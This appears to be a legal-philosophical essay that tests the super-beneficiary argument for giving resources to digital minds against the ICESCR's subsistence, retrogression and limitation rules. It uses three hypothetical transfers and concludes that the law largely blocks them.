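# Subsistence, self-determination and resource sovereignty in human rights law as limits on transferring resources to digital minds

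## The claim that resources should go to digital minds, and the law that would judge it

International human rights law consists of the treaties and customary rules that set out what states owe to people. Under it, most states have undertaken to secure food, housing and health care for the people in their territory, to let peoples dispose of their own natural wealth, and not to deprive any people of its means of subsistence. Governments negotiated the main texts in the two decades after the Second World War, when the rival claimants to land, water or public money were other humans, or the states and companies they ran.

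Philosophers have since described another possible claimant, the digital mind, which in this debate means a mind that runs on computer hardware and has interests that matter morally for its own sake. If such minds could turn electricity, metals and money into well-being far more efficiently than humans can, several moral theories would give them the stronger claim to those resources. A government or company might one day act on that claim at the expense of people who depend on the same resources. Whether current international law would forbid this is a separate question from whether the claim is morally sound, and the answer depends on the wording of rules that were not written with digital minds in view.

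### Super-beneficiaries

The fullest version of the claim comes from Shulman and Bostrom (2020), then researchers at Oxford University. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, they define a super-beneficiary as "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". They prefer this term to "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 name for an imaginary creature that gains more from each sacrifice others make than they lose by it. Nozick meant the creature as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most total well-being.

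Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in several ways that depend on ordinary facts about software. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a program exactly and quickly, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a few years as a human population does in centuries, and its collective claim to resources would grow with it. Each digital mind would probably also need fewer resources than a human. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think faster, since computer chips already run at rates millions of times higher than the firing rates of human neurons. A mind that lived through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year would gain far more than a human from each further year of operation. Designers might also free digital minds from boredom and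 habituation, which cut short most human pleasures.

On a simple utilitarian view, and assuming everyone complies, humans ought to hand over everything to digital minds and let humanity perish, unless humans remain useful as a means. Many ethical theories reject this conclusion. Some hold that giving away one's own possessions goes beyond duty and that taking other people's is wrong, however much good it does. Shulman and Bostrom reply that principles most people already accept cause problems even without utilitarianism, and they give universal basic income as an example.

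Suppose a state pays every resident a basic income out of taxation because AI has put people out of work, and digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it as humans. As the digital population multiplies, the money runs short. If the state pays everyone the same amount, the payment falls below what a human needs to survive, towards what a digital mind needs. If it instead pays unequal amounts to produce equal benefits, most of the money goes to the minds that are cheapest to keep, because a sum that gives a human one more day could give a digital mind a year. To avoid both results, the state must either favour humans over minds of equal moral status and greater need, or restrict how fast digital minds reproduce. A later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), holds that a universal safety net would need such restrictions in the short run.

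Shulman and Bostrom treat favouring humans as something that needs a defence. They consider the argument that a community may put its own members first, as states do when they support their own citizens more generously than poorer foreigners. They point out that people have used similar ideas to justify oppressing human groups and abusing animals, and they ask whether discrimination against digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. Even if that preference were justified, it would extend to digital minds that work in the community as administrators or assistants. Under human rights law, by contrast, a person holds the rights simply by being human, and a government that takes away what the person lives on must justify doing so.

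Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend a total transfer. They compare three policies:

- all resources go to humans;
- all resources go to super-beneficiaries;
- 99.99% of resources go to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

A utilitarian would consider the 99.99% policy about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. It may also be more than 90% as good, by ordinary human standards, as humans keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world enormously richer. If each side makes a small sacrifice, therefore, neither risks a catastrophe. The compromise also hedges against error in one's moral theory, gives weight to a range of moral views, and gives both sides a reason to cooperate.

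*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for the research firm Arb Research, contains objections that bear on each of these steps. One is that a vast population may produce a great deal of well-being without using resources more efficiently than humans do. That is right by definition, but a trillion eligible claimants would place the same demand on a treasury whether or not they were efficient. The objection to the basic-income example is stronger. Many countries pay disability benefits that other residents cannot claim, and few people call this unfair, so a state could pay humans more on the ground that they need more to survive. Equal payment would then no longer be the natural starting point. But a state that could not afford to meet every need would still have to choose between the claimant who needs most and the claimant who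 gains most per unit spent.

The critique's remaining objection is that the 90% figure is unsupported, except presumably by the idea that extra wealth matters little to someone who is already rich. A lawyer would see a more basic problem, which is that whether people can eat depends on the size of the economy as well as their share of it. In an astronomically large economy, 0.01% might keep every human in luxury, but in an economy of today's size, most people would die. Bostrom and Shulman come closer to a legal standard when they suggest minimum levels for humans, ranging from access to "at least a fantastically good life" for everyone to control of a significant fraction, such as 10%, of all accessible natural resources and wealth.

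All of this assumes that digital minds will exist. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that such systems are possible and a 65% probability that one will be created by 2100. Respondents were much more doubtful about super-beneficiaries, which are individual minds with over a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare. The median estimate was that these would account for 7.5% of all digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind, and the most common answer was zero. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. Their question about super-beneficiaries concerned capacity rather than efficiency, so doubts about such minds do not count against large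 populations of minds that each need few resources. The basic-income example requires only the latter.

### Three test transfers

"99.99% of resources" is too abstract to check against a treaty article, so this section uses three imagined cases, each with a specific actor and a specific loss. In all three, the purpose is to benefit digital minds for their own sake.

In the budget transfer, a state halves its spending on health care, food support and housing and uses the money to run digital minds. It also orders utilities to supply data centres with water and power before households. Residents keep their private property, but the poorest can no longer get enough food, clean water or medical treatment.

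In the land transfer, a people lives by herding, fishing and small farming on land that contains metals for computer hardware. The state licenses a company to clear the land, mine it and build data centres there, or the company moves in without a licence and the state does not stop it. The people has not agreed and has no other territory to live from.

In the transfer of unowned resources, a company with a state's licence mines the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, and later the Moon and asteroids, and devotes everything it extracts to digital minds. No living person loses food, income or a home. Humans lose only a share in resources that they or their descendants might have used. This could be the largest of the three cases by quantity, since Bostrom and Shulman expect the overwhelming majority of future resources to lie in outer space. They also think existing territorial and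 property arrangements offer no stable framework there.

### Treaties, custom and peremptory norms

The rules of international law come mainly from treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that are parties to it. Custom is a general practice that states follow because they regard it as law. It binds even states that have signed nothing, except possibly a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming. A few rules, called peremptory norms, bind states even if they agree otherwise, such as the prohibitions of genocide and slavery. States could in principle amend an ordinary treaty rule that blocked a transfer of resources to digital minds, but a new treaty that conflicted with a peremptory norm would be void.

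Old treaties rarely mention new problems, so lawyers interpret them using the method in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. They give the words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, applied this method in its May 2026 advisory opinion, *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026). It concluded that the 1948 labour convention protects the right to strike, even though the text never mentions strikes, because a strike can fall within the ordinary meaning of a trade union's "activities". By the same reasoning, the lack of any mention of digital minds in a 1960s treaty does not settle whether the treaty restricts transferring resources to them.

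### The two Covenants and the states outside them

The modern catalogue of human rights begins with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. The Declaration is a resolution, not a treaty, so it does not itself bind states, although some of its contents have become customary law. The Assembly adopted two treaties in 1966 to turn the catalogue into binding law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) protects life, liberty, fair trial and free expression, among other rights. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR) covers work, food, housing, health and education. Both open with the same Article 1, on the self-determination of peoples, which includes the ban on depriving a people of its own means of subsistence.

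The International Court of Justice counted 173 parties to the ICESCR and 175 to the ICCPR in May 2026. The most important absentee from the ICESCR is the United States. American diplomats were central to putting economic and social rights into the Universal Declaration, as CSIS's *Whither the United States on Economic, Social, and Cultural Rights?* recounts, and President Jimmy Carter later signed the Covenant. The United States has never ratified it, however, so it is not a party. *US Mission to the UN Takes Aim at Human Rights, Gender, Disarmament* (Acheson 2026) reports that the government has withdrawn from 66 international organisations, so ratification looks no nearer now. A 2021 table from the NUS Centre for International Law also shows no signature or accession by Malaysia, Singapore or Brunei. Cuba, the Comoros, Kiribati and Saint Lucia are parties to neither Covenant.

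This gap matters for digital minds because the experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed expected companies to lead production in the first decade, mostly in the United States and China. The United States is a party only to the ICCPR (United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law, 2021), while China has ratified the ICESCR but only signed the ICCPR. The shared Article 1 therefore binds both countries, but the treaty rules on food, housing and health bind China and not the United States. A state can also narrow its obligations by attaching reservations when it joins a treaty. The United Kingdom did so with the ICESCR, and the treaty's monitoring committee has urged it to withdraw its reservations, including those to Article 1, according to the Equality and Human Rights Commission's *ICESCR concluding observations 2025, paragraph 9*.

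Under both Covenants, states owe the duties. The rights mostly belong to individuals, but those in Article 1 belong to peoples, a term no treaty defines. Lawyers commonly divide a state's duties into three. The duty to respect forbids the state to interfere with what people have, as the government does in the budget transfer when it puts data centres ahead of households. The duty to protect requires the state to stop others from interfering, so a state that lets a company seize land may be in breach even if no official took part. The duty to fulfil requires active measures, such as funding clinics or food support, for people who cannot meet these needs themselves.

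### The weight of committees and advisory opinions

The Human Rights Committee monitors the ICCPR, and the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights monitors the ICESCR. Both are made up of independent experts. States report to the ICESCR's committee about two years after joining and every five years after that, according to the Scottish Human Rights Commission's *The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR)*. The system is short of money. UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Holds Annual Meeting with States* (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Preeti Saran, told governments that the UN treaty bodies lost over 30% of their meeting time in 2025.

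Both committees publish general comments, which set out how they interpret particular articles. Much of the detail in the law of subsistence comes from these comments, although they do not bind states. The International Court of Justice has held since 2010 that it should give "great weight" to the Human Rights Committee's interpretations but is "in no way obliged" to follow them. In 2026 it applied the same approach to the supervisory bodies of the International Labour Organization, adding that a supervisory body's view does not by itself prove that the parties to a treaty agree on what it means.

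The Court adopted the 2026 opinion by ten votes to four, and the judges disagreed on this point. Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026) reports that Judge Bhandari thought "great weight" suitable for human rights committees with quasi-judicial authority but too strong for the labour bodies. Judge Tomka objected that a reading many states have persistently contested cannot serve as authoritative guidance. Bhandari's criticism does not weaken the authority of the two Covenant committees, but Tomka's could where a general comment goes well beyond what states have accepted.

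An advisory opinion is a legal answer to a question from an authorised body. It does not bind anyone the way a judgment binds the parties to a case. The Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* calls it "non-binding but authoritative". In practice, a government that ignores one will find it hard to persuade other states that its own reading of the law is correct.

### Questions for each rule

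Whether a rule would stop a particular transfer depends on who holds the right, whom the rule binds, what triggers it and what exceptions it allows. A right that belongs to a people may not help scattered households who lose their food support, and future generations may hold no enforceable right at all. A treaty that binds states may not apply to a company unless some state had a duty to control it. Some rules apply as soon as a government cuts existing protection. Others apply only when people can no longer survive, and these would permit a very large transfer so long as everyone still had enough to live on. Several rights give way to the general welfare, emergencies or a shortage of resources, and a government defending the budget transfer would try to argue that the well-being of digital minds falls under one of these exceptions.

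## The minimum standard of living and the rule against cutting it

In the budget transfer, a state takes away food support, water, housing and health care that people already receive. The ICESCR addresses this most directly. Article 11 covers what people are entitled to, and Article 2(1) covers how much a state must do to provide it and how quickly. These rights belong to individuals, so a household that loses its food support can rely on them directly, at least in a state that has joined the Covenant.

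### What Article 11 covers

Under Article 11(1) of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), everyone has a right to live at an adequate standard, with proper food, clothes and a home. The right also extends to "the continuous improvement of living conditions".

An "adequate" standard of living requires more than survival. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights explained what this means for housing in General Comment 4 (1991), which appears in the United Nations' *Compilation of General Comments and General Recommendations* (2008). In the Committee's view, people need more than a roof; they need somewhere to live in security, peace and dignity. A home must have safe drinking water, sanitation, and energy for cooking, heating and lighting, at a cost that leaves money for other basic needs. A state that ordered utilities to supply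 data centres before households could therefore violate the right to housing without evicting anyone. The Committee also requires legal protection against forced eviction, even for people who occupy land informally, which is relevant to the land transfer.

"Continuous improvement" is harder to apply because the drafters specified no rate or end point. But a policy of freezing human living standards while the economy grows many times larger does not fit the ordinary meaning of the words.

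Article 11(2) adds a "fundamental" right to be free from hunger. States must improve how they produce, conserve and distribute food, partly by reforming farming to achieve "the most efficient development and utilization of natural resources". This phrase concerns growing and distributing food, and the next clause concerns sharing world food supplies fairly "in relation to need". Read in context, as the Vienna Convention requires, the phrase does not support moving resources from people who need food to minds that would gain more from electricity, although someone arguing for super-beneficiaries might quote it because their claim rests on efficiency.

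### What Article 2(1) requires of a state

Under Article 2(1), each state undertakes to take steps, "to the maximum of its available resources", towards "progressively" achieving the Covenant rights in full. The Committee interpreted these words in General Comment 3 (1990).

The duty to take steps applies at once. A state must begin within a reasonably short time of joining the Covenant, and its measures must be deliberate, concrete and aimed at the goal. It may choose its own methods and any economic system, as long as the system is democratic and respects human rights. The Committee ultimately decides whether the state has used all appropriate means.

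The word "progressively" is there because no country can build every clinic and house it needs in a year. States must respect civil and political rights immediately, but they may reach the full standard of food, housing and health care over time, provided they move as quickly and effectively as they can.

"Available resources" include all resources within the state, not only the government's budget, and whatever the state can obtain through international assistance. The richer a state is, the more it must do. If digital minds made a country a hundred times wealthier, its duties to its human residents would grow, at least until it had fully met their rights. But the Covenant does not reserve any percentage of national wealth for humans.

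"Maximum" cannot mean all of a state's money either, since states also pay for courts, roads and armies. A government could presumably fund some digital minds, just as it may fund an opera house. The Committee has limited that freedom in two ways. It requires each state to secure a minimum standard of living first, and it restricts cuts to existing protection.

### The minimum core

The minimum core is the essential level of each right that a state must provide before it turns to anything else. The words do not appear in the treaty. The Committee set out the idea in General Comment 3, after it and its predecessor had spent more than a decade examining states' reports, and it gave the reason that the Covenant would otherwise lose most of its purpose. The test works as follows:

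1. The Committee asks whether any significant number of people lack essential food, essential primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic education.
2. If they do, it presumes that the state is in breach.
3. The state can rebut the presumption by blaming a lack of resources, but it must show that it made every effort to use everything it had to meet these needs first.
4. Even a state that succeeds must keep monitoring the shortfall and protect its most vulnerable people through low-cost programmes.

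The Committee was stricter in General Comment 14, on the right to health, which the United Nations (2000) published ten years later. Its core obligations cover freedom from hunger, basic housing and sanitation, safe water, essential drugs and a national health strategy. A state cannot "under any circumstances whatsoever" justify failing to meet these obligations. The Committee calls them non-derogable, meaning a government may not suspend them even in an emergency.

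General Comments 3 and 14 conflict when a state is too poor to meet its core obligations. A government that has spent everything it can on food and medicine has a defence under General Comment 3 but is still in breach under General Comment 14. An absolute duty makes sense for the items on the health list that cost little, such as drawing up a strategy or ending discrimination in access to clinics. It makes less sense for drugs that a country cannot afford. General Comment 3 is also closer to the treaty, because Article 2(1) ties the duty to available resources. A state would have a good argument against the stricter version, since general comments do not bind it.

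This disagreement makes no difference to the budget transfer, which would fail even the more lenient test. The state had the money for food and health care and chose to spend it on digital minds, so it cannot claim that it lacked the resources. General Comment 14 distinguishes states that are unable to comply from those that are unwilling, and its examples of violations include misallocating public resources in a way that causes people to lose health care.

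### How much water is enough

A duty to provide a minimum is difficult to enforce unless someone decides how much the minimum is. *Mazibuko v City of Johannesburg* (O'Regan, 2009), a judgment of South Africa's Constitutional Court, dealt with a case in which this problem was central. Five residents of Phiri, a poor part of Soweto, challenged the city's water policy. Johannesburg gave every account holder 6 kilolitres of free water a month, and once this was used up, new prepaid meters stopped the flow until the household bought credit.

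The city had followed a national regulation that set the minimum at 25 litres per person per day or 6 kilolitres per household per month. Six kilolitres a month is about 200 litres a day, or 25 litres each for eight people. But twenty people lived on the plot of the first applicant, Lindiwe Mazibuko, so the same allowance would have given them about 10 litres each. The residents asked for 50 litres per person a day.

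The High Court agreed with them in 2008 and ordered the city to provide 50 litres. The Supreme Court of Appeal reduced the figure to 42, which it considered enough for a dignified life. The Constitutional Court then set aside both orders, declined to name any quantity and upheld the city's policy as reasonable.

O'Regan gave two main reasons. One was the wording of the constitution. It gives everyone a right of access to sufficient water but requires the state only to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to achieve that right progressively. Millions of South Africans had no basic water supply when the constitution came into force, so its drafters could not have meant to let each of them claim a full supply at once. The Court had rejected a minimum core for similar reasons in earlier cases on housing and HIV medicine.

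Her other reason was that courts are badly placed to set such targets. Elected governments can investigate social conditions, set targets within a budget and answer to voters for the result. In court, the expert witnesses disagreed about what "sufficient" meant even for piped water in brick houses with flush toilets. A fixed number might also become too rigid as circumstances changed.

The judges applied South Africa's constitution rather than the ICESCR, which the country had signed but not yet ratified. But the constitution's wording is close to that of Article 2(1), so courts elsewhere might reason the same way. The ruling that courts should not set quantities would help a government planning the budget transfer, but the rest of the judgment would help it much less. O'Regan held that a policy is unreasonable if it makes no provision for those most desperately in need, and the budget transfer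 leaves the poorest in that position. She also confirmed that the state must not interfere with the social and economic rights people already enjoy. The budget transfer takes water away, whereas the residents of Phiri were asking for more free water.

### Whether the core has any definite content

Legal scholars have raised a similar difficulty about the Committee's own standard. In 2008, Katharine Young examined attempts to derive the minimum core from what is essential to human life and dignity, from what states already agree on, and from lists of specific obligations, and concluded that none of them gave it definite content. *Conceptualising minimum core obligations under the right to health* (2012) lists open questions, including whether the core is the same in every country, whether a state may ever restrict it, and whether it guarantees particular goods or only reasonable efforts to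 provide them.

A government that wanted to free up resources would benefit from this uncertainty, since it could argue for the lowest plausible figure. Johannesburg had 3.2 million people in the 2001 census. In a city of that size, the difference between 25 and 50 litres per person per day is 80 million litres a day, which data centres could use if the lower figure were accepted.

David Bilchitz, whom O'Regan cites among the commentators favouring a minimum core, had offered an answer in 2007. He argued that the need is the same everywhere, though the means of meeting it vary. Everyone needs enough water to stay alive and healthy, whether it comes from a borehole or a tap. A court can state that standard and leave the method to the government.

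His answer deals well with differences between town and country, but it does not settle whether 25, 42 or 50 litres is enough for people with the same plumbing. Some cases are still clear, since a household with no safe water is below every figure proposed in *Mazibuko*. The objection therefore matters most for a transfer that leaves people near the minimum, and it is a weak defence of one that leaves them hungry.

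### The cost of a minimum for everyone

The World Bank's poverty line gives a rough idea of how much of the world economy a bare minimum would take. The Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day in 2021 prices, adjusted for what money buys in each country. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so giving each of them that amount would cost:

8.2 billion × $3.00 × 365 ≈ $9.0 trillion a year

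World output in the same prices is roughly $170 trillion a year, which puts the cost at about 5.3% of it.

If the human share in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise were 0.01% of today's output, humans would receive $17 billion a year, or about two dollars each, which is less than one day's income at the poverty line. For 0.01% to cover the whole $9.0 trillion, output would have to grow about 530-fold. At 3% a year, with no population growth, that would take around 210 years. The growth that Shulman and Bostrom expect from digital minds would be more than enough.

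The calculation has several limits:

- The poverty line is not a legal standard, and $3.00 a day falls well short of the adequate food, clothing and housing in Article 11. At $8.30 a day, the World Bank's line for upper-middle-income countries, the cost rises to about 15% of output, and the required growth to roughly 1,460-fold.
- The prices are those that people face now. If digital minds bid up the price of land and energy, $3.00 would buy less food and shelter.
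- A share of output is not the same as a share of resources. Humans could receive plenty of money and still lack water if data centres had first call on the local supply.
- The figures assume an equal payment to every person. If some people took more than their share, others would fall below the line.

### Tests for a cut

A poverty line does not protect people who live well above it. They would have to rely on the Committee's rule against retrogressive measures, which are deliberate steps that lower existing protection of an economic or social right. Under General Comment 3, a state must consider any such step with the greatest care and justify it by reference to all the Covenant rights together, while making full use of its maximum available resources.

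The Committee set out the rule in more detail in General Comment 19 (2007), on social security. Warwick (2016), in *Socio-economic rights during economic crises*, treats this as the fullest statement of the rule. The Committee asks whether the state had a reasonable justification for the cut, studied the alternatives, involved the people affected and arranged an independent review. It also asks whether the cut discriminates, does lasting harm or pushes anyone below the minimum.

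After the financial crisis of 2008, many governments cut public spending, and the Committee's chair wrote to all the parties. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *Letter dated 16 May 2012* (2012) contains four requirements for such a policy:

- It must be temporary and last only as long as the crisis.
- It must be necessary and proportionate, in the sense that any other policy, or doing nothing, would harm economic, social and cultural rights more.
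- It must not discriminate, and it must include all possible measures, such as taxes, to stop disadvantaged people from bearing a disproportionate share.
- It must identify the minimum core and protect it throughout.

The budget transfer fails all four requirements. No crisis forces the state to act, and the digital minds would need power and maintenance for as long as they ran. The poorest residents lose the most and fall below the core. The second requirement matters most for the philosophical argument because, under it, states may compare policies only by their effect on economic, social and cultural rights. Unless digital minds hold those rights, their well-being does not count in that comparison, however great it is.

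Warwick argues that the letter weakened the earlier rule. Two of the letter's four requirements, on discrimination and the minimum core, already applied to every state at all times, and the new list left out participation and independent review. He also finds two ways to read "necessary and proportionate". The strict reading requires a state to choose the policy that least damages the rights. The other, which he considers more plausible, requires a cut to be proportionate to the crisis and to show due regard for the rights. This would let a government weigh the rights against economic goals. It could argue that digital minds had become vital to the economy and that households must give up electricity to keep them running. But that argument rests on the minds' usefulness to humans, whereas in the budget transfer the state acts for the minds' own sake.

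The letter's legal status is also uncertain. Warwick notes that it may not even count as soft law (non-binding rules that still carry some legal influence). Even so, by the time he wrote, the Committee had cited the letter or repeated its wording to ten of the 54 states it had examined since 2012. A later Committee document (United Nations, 2016) applies the same test of necessity and proportionality to cuts connected with international loans.

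### An absolute minimum and a protected level

The minimum core is an absolute amount, while the rule on retrogression protects whatever level people have already reached. Suppose the agreed minimum is 50 litres of water per person a day. A city that cuts its residents' supply from 150 litres to 60 still meets the minimum core, but it has taken a retrogressive step and must justify it. A city that has never supplied more than 20 litres has cut nothing, but the Committee would presume that it was in breach of the core.

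The budget transfer violates both rules, because it cuts services and leaves people below any plausible minimum. If the state stopped cutting while everyone still had the essentials, only the rule against retrogression would apply. The outcome would then depend on the state's justification, including whether benefits to digital minds could count as "general welfare" under Article 4.

A government could comply with both rules by holding spending on its human residents constant and giving all future growth to digital minds. No one would fall below the core or lose anything they had. But as long as some residents lacked adequate food, housing or health care, the state would be failing to use the maximum of its available resources for them. Once everyone had an adequate standard of living, the main obstacle left in Article 11 would be the right to continuous improvement. The government could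 satisfy the wording of that clause with small gains each year, even as the human share of the economy fell towards 0.01%.

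## When economic and social rights may be limited for the general welfare

A government that carried out the budget transfer could argue that it had lawfully limited its residents' rights, because under Article 4 of the ICESCR, states may limit economic and social rights to promote the general welfare. If the well-being of digital minds is part of the general welfare, and there are enough of them, taking resources from humans might promote it.

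In the text that the United Nations (1966) adopted, a limitation must meet four conditions:

- It must be "determined by law".
- It must be "compatible with the nature of these rights".
- Its sole purpose must be to promote "the general welfare".
- It must do so "in a democratic society".

A state can invoke Article 4 without an emergency. Cahill-Ripley (2026), in *Why Do States Invoke Article 4 to Limit ESCRs?*, finds that states rarely invoked it before the 2008 financial crisis, and that the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights rarely interpreted it. Lawyers therefore rely heavily on the drafting history and expert opinion.

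### How the drafters narrowed the clause

The wording comes from Article 29(2) of the Universal Declaration, which permits limits for the sake of other people's rights and freedoms, morality, public order and the general welfare. In 1951 the United States proposed a similar list for the planned treaty. The UN Commission on Human Rights' *Summary Record of the Two Hundred and Thirty-Sixth Meeting* (1951) covers the debate that followed.

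The Soviet delegate, Morosov, said the true aim of the American proposal was to give states loopholes to evade rights that were already inadequate. Eleanor Roosevelt, the American delegate, then argued that the article would protect individuals from undue limits by the state. She also thought some limits were unavoidable because a state cannot always give everyone the same thing at the same time. She gave the example of priority in health services.

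The Commission then made two changes. Chile proposed that any limit be compatible with the nature of the rights, and this passed by seven votes to two, with nine abstentions. Uruguay proposed removing every ground except the general welfare, which passed by six to two, with ten abstentions. The chairman, Charles Malik of Lebanon, preferred the word "welfare" to "interest" because it was more positive. The final vote on the clause was eleven to six, with one abstention.

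Both changes narrowed the exception, but so many delegates abstained that the votes are weak evidence of what governments in general intended. René Cassin of France supported the principle but voted against the amended text, complaining that delegates had improvised the wording orally and that nobody could judge its implications.

Some delegates later wanted to restore the grounds that Uruguay had removed. The United Nations' *Annotations on the text of the draft International Covenants on Human Rights* (1955) summarises the reply that the treaty set only a necessary minimum and that Article 5(1) already dealt with the rights of others. Opponents also feared that states would use the additional grounds to stop peoples from controlling their natural resources.

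This history removes one possible defence of the budget transfer. If a country gave digital minds legal rights, its government might want to limit human rights to protect "the rights and freedoms of others", but that phrase is in the Universal Declaration, not in Article 4. Article 5(1) protects only the rights that the Covenant recognises, so it would help the government only if digital minds held rights under the Covenant itself. Otherwise, the government would have to justify the limits as promoting the general welfare.

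### What the conditions require

In June 1986, 29 experts met in Maastricht and agreed unanimously on how to interpret the Covenant. The UN Commission on Human Rights (1987) issued their conclusions as *The Limburg Principles on the Implementation of the International Covenant*. Four of the experts sat on the Committee, and the group believed that most of the principles reflected existing law. The principles do not bind states, but they contain the most detailed reading of Article 4 from that period.

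To be "determined by law", a limit must have a basis in a national law that applies generally, is clear and accessible, and is already in force when the state imposes the limit. The law must not be arbitrary, unreasonable or discriminatory, and people must have a remedy if officials abuse it. A parliament could probably meet most of these requirements by passing a statute that gave data centres priority for water and power, but a minister could not meet them just by instructing the utilities to give that priority.

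A limit is compatible with the nature of a right only if it leaves the essence of the right intact. The Limburg Principles also hold that Article 4 was never meant to limit rights affecting a person's "subsistence or survival". No delegate explicitly made that exception at the meeting of 10 May 1951, so it goes further than the record of that debate. But it follows fairly naturally from Chile's amendment. A state can restrict strikes in hospitals and still leave most workers free to strike, whereas someone without enough food has lost the main thing the right to food protects. On this view, Article 4 cannot justify taking people below the minimum core.

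The reference to a democratic society also requires the state to show that a limit does not impair the democratic functioning of society. The experts regarded respect for human rights as part of what makes a society democratic, so a majority vote would not be enough to justify a limit. This would matter if digital minds could vote, since they might become a majority within months by copying themselves.

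The experts concluded that Article 4 was mainly meant to protect individuals, much as Roosevelt had argued. The Committee repeated this in General Comment 14 and added that a state must choose the least restrictive limit available.

It is less clear which cuts Article 4 governs. The Committee uses Article 2(1) to assess cuts caused by a shortage of resources, and Article 4 to assess limits that states impose for other reasons. Amrei Müller argued in the Human Rights Law Review (2009) that states should have to meet the conditions in Article 4 whatever their reason. Article 4 would apply to the budget transfer on either approach, because the state has the money and chooses to spend it on something else.

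### Whether the welfare of digital minds counts

The best argument for counting digital minds starts from the wording of Article 4, which does not contain the word "human". The drafters also did not define the society whose welfare matters. Courts have allowed the meaning of general words in old treaties to change. In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2009), the International Court of Justice held that the Spanish word "comercio" in an 1858 treaty covered carrying tourists. It reasoned that states normally expect the meaning of a general term to develop when they use it in a treaty of indefinite duration. "General welfare" is such a term, and the ICESCR has no end date. If digital minds came to work, pay taxes and hold office in a society, its general welfare might include theirs.

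The welfare of digital minds could be a reason to limit human rights even if digital minds held no rights under the Covenant. A government may restrict a person's rights to achieve something that nobody has a right to, such as a beautiful coastline. In *Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights accepted animal welfare as a reason to ban slaughter without stunning, although the bans limited religious freedom.

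But the Belgian case is less helpful to digital minds than it seems, because the European Court treated animal welfare as part of public morals. The European Convention on Human Rights lists public morals as a ground for limiting rights, while the drafters of the ICESCR considered morality as a ground and left it out.

The Preamble to the ICESCR is the best evidence for reading "general welfare" as covering only humans. It derives the Covenant rights from "the inherent dignity of the human person" and refers to "all members of the human family". Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty's preamble is part of the context in which lawyers must read its articles. According to the United Nations annotations, the General Assembly's 1950 decision to include economic and social rights in the planned treaty was also justified by what the "human person" needs to be free.

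The UN Commission on Human Rights' *Draft International Covenant on Human Rights and Measures of Implementation* (1951) provides similar evidence from the week in which the Commission approved the limitation clause. It places the clause beside a pledge to strive for food, clothing and shelter for "every human being", as essential to "livelihood and well-being". States left this pledge out of the final treaty, so it does not control the meaning of Article 4, but it suggests that the drafters had human well-being in mind. The Limburg experts later defined general welfare as the well-being of "the people as a whole".

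Another objection is that "general welfare" can mean welfare shared across a society rather than the largest total. On that meaning, a policy that makes a trillion digital minds happy while the poorest residents go hungry does not promote the general welfare, even if digital minds are full members of society. Shulman and Bostrom's argument for super-beneficiaries depends on adding up well-being, so that a large enough gain to digital minds outweighs any loss to humans. If "general welfare" meant the largest total, the drafters' narrow exception would permit almost any limit once the digital population was large enough. Even if digital minds count, the government must therefore also persuade a court or committee to add up welfare in this way to justify the budget transfer.

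The human-only reading is stronger today because it fits the Preamble and what the drafters appear to have meant, but it could weaken over time. The Vienna Convention requires interpreters to consider later practice that shows the parties agree on a treaty's meaning, so states could come to include digital minds without amending the Covenant. One country could not do this alone by declaring digital minds members of its society.

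### What each reading means for the budget transfer

If only human welfare counts, the budget transfer has no permitted purpose, since the state makes it for the sake of digital minds. A government might instead claim that the transfer would benefit humans, for example because digital minds would find cures for diseases. It would then have to show that this was its real purpose and that a smaller cut could not achieve the same benefit.

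If the general welfare includes the welfare of digital minds, the government may have a permitted purpose, but the transfer is still not a permitted limitation. It leaves the poorest residents without enough food, clean water or medical treatment, which is incompatible with the nature of their rights to these things. The size of the benefit makes no difference, because compatibility is a separate condition from purpose.

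The choice between the two readings matters more for a smaller transfer. Suppose the city in the earlier example, which cuts its residents' water but keeps them above the minimum core, uses the saved water to cool computers that run digital minds. The city cannot justify this by the benefit to the minds on the human-only reading, but it might be able to on the inclusive reading if it acted under a clear law and no less restrictive option would have worked. Much of what people in rich countries have lies above the minimum, so the inclusive reading could expose a large amount of human wealth to claims on behalf of digital minds.

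### Why no reading permits destroying a right

Article 5(1) prevents a government from using Article 4 to abolish a right. Under its text, nothing in the Covenant gives any state, group or person a right to do anything "aimed at the destruction" of the Covenant rights. The drafters took this rule from Article 30 of the Universal Declaration. One aim was to stop fascist and other totalitarian movements from invoking human rights to justify their activities.

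Article 5(1) covers acts aimed at destroying rights and acts aimed at limiting them more than the Covenant allows. Some delegates objected during the drafting that it would be hard to know which acts were "aimed at" destroying a right. But a statute that deliberately cuts food support below what people need is aimed at limiting rights more than the Covenant allows, even if the government says its ultimate purpose was to help digital minds and the loss of human rights was only a side effect. The Limburg experts concluded that states have no general or implied power to limit rights beyond what the law specifically provides.

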